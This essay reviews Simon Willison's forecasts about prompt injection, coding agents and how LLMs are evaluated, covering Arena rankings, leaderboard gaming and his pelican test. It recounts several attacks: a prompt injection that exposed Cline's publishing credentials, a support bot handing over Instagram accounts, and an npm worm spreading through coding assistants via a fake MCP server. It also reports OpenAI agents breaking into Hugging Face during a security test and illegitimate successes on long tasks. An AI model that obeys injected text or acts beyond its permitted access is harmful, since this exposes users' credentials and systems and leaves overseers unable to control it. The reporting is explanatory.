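So the premise still holds, though less strongly than in 2024. Deceiving the best models now takes skill and persistence, but nobody can promise it won't happen.

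### The disaster Willison kept predicting

In January 2026 Willison admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, "and every six months it doesn't happen". He then predicted another within the year, a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents. The worst version he could think of was a worm that infects programmers' computers and adds itself to the software packages they publish.

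He took the comparison from Rehberger, who had applied the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" to AI. Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had known for years about a faulty seal, but repeated successful launches led NASA to stop taking the risk seriously. Willison included himself in the warning because he routinely runs coding agents without approving their actions and hasn't yet been harmed by it.

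Several incidents in 2026 came close to what Willison had in mind. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a prompt injection could expose the credentials used to publish Cline, a coding agent. Before Cline's developers had fixed the problem, an attacker published a compromised release, which installed OpenClaw on users' computers but did nothing worse. By June hackers had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot for access. The bot was obeying the person it was talking to, and Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection. In July *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) described a worm called SANDWORM_MODE in npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The worm stole developers' keys and used a fake MCP server to spread through AI coding assistants.

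SANDWORM_MODE is the closest match to the worm Willison had described. But two weeks after Antipov's report, Willison still wrote that he hoped the disaster wouldn't happen by the end of the year, and by mid-September he had reported nothing on that scale. Criminals have used prompt injection, as the Cline case shows, but the catastrophe he predicted had not happened. Rehberger would reply that this doesn't show agents are safe, since NASA also had a good record before the Challenger disaster in 1986.

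### Why coding agents worked anyway

Willison's conclusion held up less well than his premise. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as the second item in an announcement about a new model. By December it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Willison called the release the most impactful event of 2025. He dates the biggest improvement to November 2025, which he calls an "inflection point" in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026). By January he was writing less than a tenth of his code by hand. Search also improved, and ChatGPT could often answer even his more complex research questions.

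Reasoning models had got better at using tools, but they were still gullible. Gullibility does limited harm in programming. If an agent acts on false information about a program, the code will often fail when it runs, and the agent can use the error message to try again. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo bad changes. The agent also works mainly on the user's own material, where attackers have had little chance to plant anything, and it often runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do.

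A search agent constantly reads untrusted text, but it produces a report with links, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent's payment to a dishonest hotel is harder to check in advance or reverse.

This explains only part of the success. Coding agents also read other people's packages and web pages, and many users run them on their own computers with the safeguards off. Those users accepted the risk because the agents were so useful. Willison had argued that people couldn't trust agents and so wouldn't get much use out of them, but people will use a tool they don't fully trust if it saves them enough work.

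METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has measured how much longer the tasks that models can complete have become. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The best models of 2024 had horizons under 30 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in November 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, after METR corrected a first estimate of about 14.5. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no published horizon in October 2026.

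The long horizons are less certain than the short ones. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to update the test. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. A 50% chance of success is also a low standard, which may be good enough for code that someone will test but which few people would accept from a travel agent.

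A long horizon also doesn't prove that agents save time. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. This supports Bjarnason's warning that people can't judge these tools by trying them, and it should lower confidence in Willison's sense of his own productivity. But the developers were working on projects they knew very well, with tools that predate most of the improvement in coding agents. METR's follow-up in February 2026 pointed towards a speed-up, but METR thought the data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the study or held tasks back. Their reluctance suggests that they value the tools, but the size of the benefit is still unknown.

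### Was he half right?

By September 2025 Willison had tired of avoiding the word "agent" and settled on defining it as an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. In December he judged that he had been "half right" about agents, because the science-fiction assistant that does anything you ask hadn't appeared, but agents that do useful work with tools had.

That verdict is roughly fair to the 2024 review but too harsh on the January 2025 predictions. In January, Willison ruled out only the travel agent and named coding and research as exceptions, and both judgments were right for 2025. He had made this easier by choosing a definition that he could "predict won't come to fruition". The review's section on agents made no such exceptions. It applied the gullibility argument even to research tools, which Willison was relying on within a year.

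Under the definition he chose in September, agents had arguably arrived before he wrote the review, since ChatGPT was already writing and running code in a loop in 2023. Under the travel-agent definition, his forecast looks less secure now than it did at the end of 2025. OpenClaw, which connects to its owner's messages and acts on them, had more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was two months old. Anthropic and Google have since announced general assistants. People clearly want such assistants, and Irarrázaval's challenge suggests that a good model can resist many amateur attacks, but it would take much stronger evidence to show that an assistant can safely shop with its owner's credit card. It's still possible that a trustworthy travel agent will have to wait for AGI, even though coding agents didn't.

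Willison's argument also didn't cover agents that cause harm without an outsider deceiving them. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, this happened that July, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test.

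## How models and applications are tested

The prompt injection defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong because their developers had mostly tested them against fixed sets of attacks. Willison had already written in the 2024 review that people who build on LLMs needed better evals, which are repeatable tests of a model or of an application built on one. Testing a model is separate from testing an application, since a model can top every ranking and still misfile a customer's refund request.

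Willison complained that developers had little good guidance on writing evals for their applications. He called Chatbot Arena the most useful place to get a "vibes-based" impression of a model's quality.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types in a prompt, and the site sends it to two randomly chosen models without naming them. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because visitors keep bringing new prompts, a laboratory can't simply train its model on the answers, as it could with a fixed set of questions.

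The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes, assuming that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. If model A is rated 100 points above model B, the formula predicts that A will win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of their contests. A simple average of wins would overrate a model that had mostly faced weak opponents, and the formula corrects for that.

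Chatbot Arena ratings measure what voters like, which may not be what makes a model useful. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (April 2025), Willison noted that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tended to do well. He had become suspicious of the ratings because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his preferred model for daily work, ranked only 20th.

### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

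Meta released Llama 4 the same month. A version that Meta had not released to the public ranked near the top of the Arena. Willison (2025) quoted a statement from Arena that Meta had customised its entry to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version to its ranking.

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem went beyond one model. The researchers examined data from about 2 million contests and found that companies could test many unreleased variants under anonymous labels, then publish only the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 variants in the month before Llama 4 came out.

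This can inflate a rating even if the variants are identical. Suppose a company submits 27 copies of one model, and chance gives each rating an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two copies of their own model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

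Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was noise. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Arena estimated that a company that tested 50 variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

New votes correct for luck, as Arena says, but they don't remove the advantage a company can gain by testing 27 variants and finding the one whose style voters like best. Arena considers such testing good because it helps companies find their best models. That depends on voters preferring the more useful model, and Llama 4 showed that a company could tune a model for votes and release something else. Arena's shorter reply on Twitter disappointed Willison because it didn't address companies' freedom to publish only their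 best-scoring variant.

The critics also had an interest in the matter, since several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena. Willison called theirs "quite a salty paper". Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. Singh and colleagues disclosed the connection, and their argument about selection doesn't depend on where they work.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a rating before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If a company has tested a model anonymously, the model's score is "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. But companies can still test several variants, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a newer version of the rules, doesn't require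 them to publish how many they tested or the scores, both of which Willison had asked for.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, some votes in 2026 favoured whichever model was on the left of the screen, and the site now adjusts for this. In June it added a ranking of agents that also uses people's behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent made.

Andrej Karpathy suggested OpenRouter's rankings as another source. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between models, and its customers pay to use them for real work, so they have good reason to choose well. Willison liked the idea but noted that one very large customer could distort the results.

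These problems do little to weaken the review's claim that many models had passed GPT-4, which other tests also supported. They matter more for ranking the top models, where a lead of 10 or 20 points may come from luck or style.

### The pelican on a bicycle

Since October 2024, Willison has also tested each new model by asking it to generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. SVG is a text-based image format, so a language model can draw by writing code. Bicycles and pelicans are both hard to draw, a pelican is the wrong shape for a bicycle, and he doubted that the training data contained anything similar. He meant the test as a joke, and in the 2024 review he called it "a pale imitation" of a real set of evals.

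While preparing a conference talk in 2025, Willison noticed that the better models drew better pelicans, but he said he had no real explanation for this. The task may draw on the same ability to plan code that helps with programming, though that is a guess. Because the reason is unknown, the pelican test could stop tracking model quality without warning.

AI labs knew about Willison's pelican test. It appeared briefly in Google's developer keynote in May 2025, and Willison talked about it in a launch video for GPT-5 that August. Readers kept asking whether companies were training for it. Willison (2025) replied in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that any company that did would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles.

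Dylan Castillo's *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026) tested systematically whether laboratories had trained their models to draw pelicans on bicycles. Castillo asked seven models to draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and had two other models help rate the 1,008 drawings. If the laboratories had trained for the test, pelicans should have come out unusually well, but they ranked sixth of the eight animals. Bicycles did no better than other vehicles, and no laboratory's models drew pelicans on bicycles significantly better than their other drawings would predict.

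The pelican test had already failed for a different reason. In April 2026, an open-weight Qwen model running on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model. It also drew a better flamingo on a unicycle, a test he had kept secret. Willison (2026) very much doubted that the Qwen model was more useful, and concluded that even the loose connection between a model's pelican drawings and its usefulness no longer held.

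Willison still tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* shows that most new models in late 2026 drew good pelicans, so the test now separates them less well. It can still show how extra reasoning improves a drawing. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for 4 cents at one reasoning setting and a much more detailed one for 24 cents at the next. The test also exposed a fault in Claude Fable 5.2, which used 128,000 tokens thinking at its highest setting and produced no drawing. For a harder comparison, Willison has added a prompt for a 3D animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York.

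### Testing an application

To test an application, a developer needs cases from that application. For example, a company might use a model to sort customers' emails into folders. The developer collects 50 real emails, including awkward ones, and has someone who knows the business choose the right folder for each. The model passes a case if it chooses the same folder. The developer runs all the cases whenever the prompt or the model changes, and adds a case when a customer reports a new kind of mistake.

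In the 2024 review, Willison quoted Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who recommends writing the tests first and then looking for a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that passes them. Willison thought a team with good evals could adopt new models faster than its competitors. That advantage has probably grown, since Arena added models to at least one of its rankings on more than half the days of October 2026.

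A small set of cases gives only a rough answer, though. If the application passes 45 of 50 cases, its score is 90%, and the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.083

That is about 8 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. If a new prompt passes 47 cases, the improvement may be luck. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take more than 860 cases. Examining the cases whose result changed takes less work and is also informative. A prompt that fixes three minor mistakes but starts sending legal complaints to the spam folder may be worse despite its higher score. The calculation also assumes that the 50 emails are typical of those the company will receive.

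It is harder to define what counts as a pass when the application writes text. There may be many good replies to an angry customer, and a developer who uses another model to judge them also has to check that model's judgments.

Even specialists make mistakes in defining what a score measures. Arena's agent ranking includes a score for "steerability", which at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model therefore had more chances to score if it made more mistakes, and earned no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena changed the method in September 2026, and two weeks later it corrected a similar flaw in its score for command-line work, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong.

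It is less clear whether developers now have the guidance Willison wanted. He didn't return to that complaint in the 2025 review, which has sections on pelicans and on ready-made test collections but none on how to write evals for an application. Even good guidance would leave some of the difficulty, because general advice can cover how to collect cases and work out a margin of error, but not which mistakes a particular company's customers would mind most.

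### Conformance suites

Programmers often already have good tests, such as conformance suites, which check whether a program follows a standard. The html5lib tests, for example, check HTML parsers, which turn the text of a web page into a structure a browser can use. Each test gives an input and the exact result a correct parser should produce.

In late 2025 Willison translated an HTML parser called JustHTML from Python into JavaScript through prompting alone, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.2. With a test suite like html5lib's, an agent can see which tests its code fails and correct it without a person finding the mistakes. He then tried something harder from his phone, and mostly succeeded, using Claude Code to translate MicroQuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript, from C into Python.

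Willison called these suites "the big unlock" for the coding agents of late 2025, and advised anyone launching a new protocol or programming language to publish one. He hoped this would help technologies too new to be in the models' training data.

This supports his emphasis on tests, though the tests were used in a way he hadn't described in 2024. He had expected developers to write evals to judge a model's work. In these projects, the agent corrected its own work using tests that other people had already written for other purposes. A parser also gives the same result each time it reads the same page, so its tests don't have the sampling problem of the 50 emails.

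A program can pass every test and still have faults that no test covers. The borrowed tests gave Willison enough confidence to run JavaScript he had written in his MicroQuickJS port, but not code from strangers, who might look for those faults.

### Right once or right every time

Most tests of models give credit for a single correct answer, but an application's users may ask the same thing in many ways. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports how models answered benchmark questions that were reworded without changing their meaning. Most models changed some of their answers. Even the most consistent models weren't perfectly consistent, and some of them were often wrong.

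Even a small error rate matters when a model has to be right every time. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, and customers ask the question in five different wordings. If the answers are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.97^5, or about 86%.
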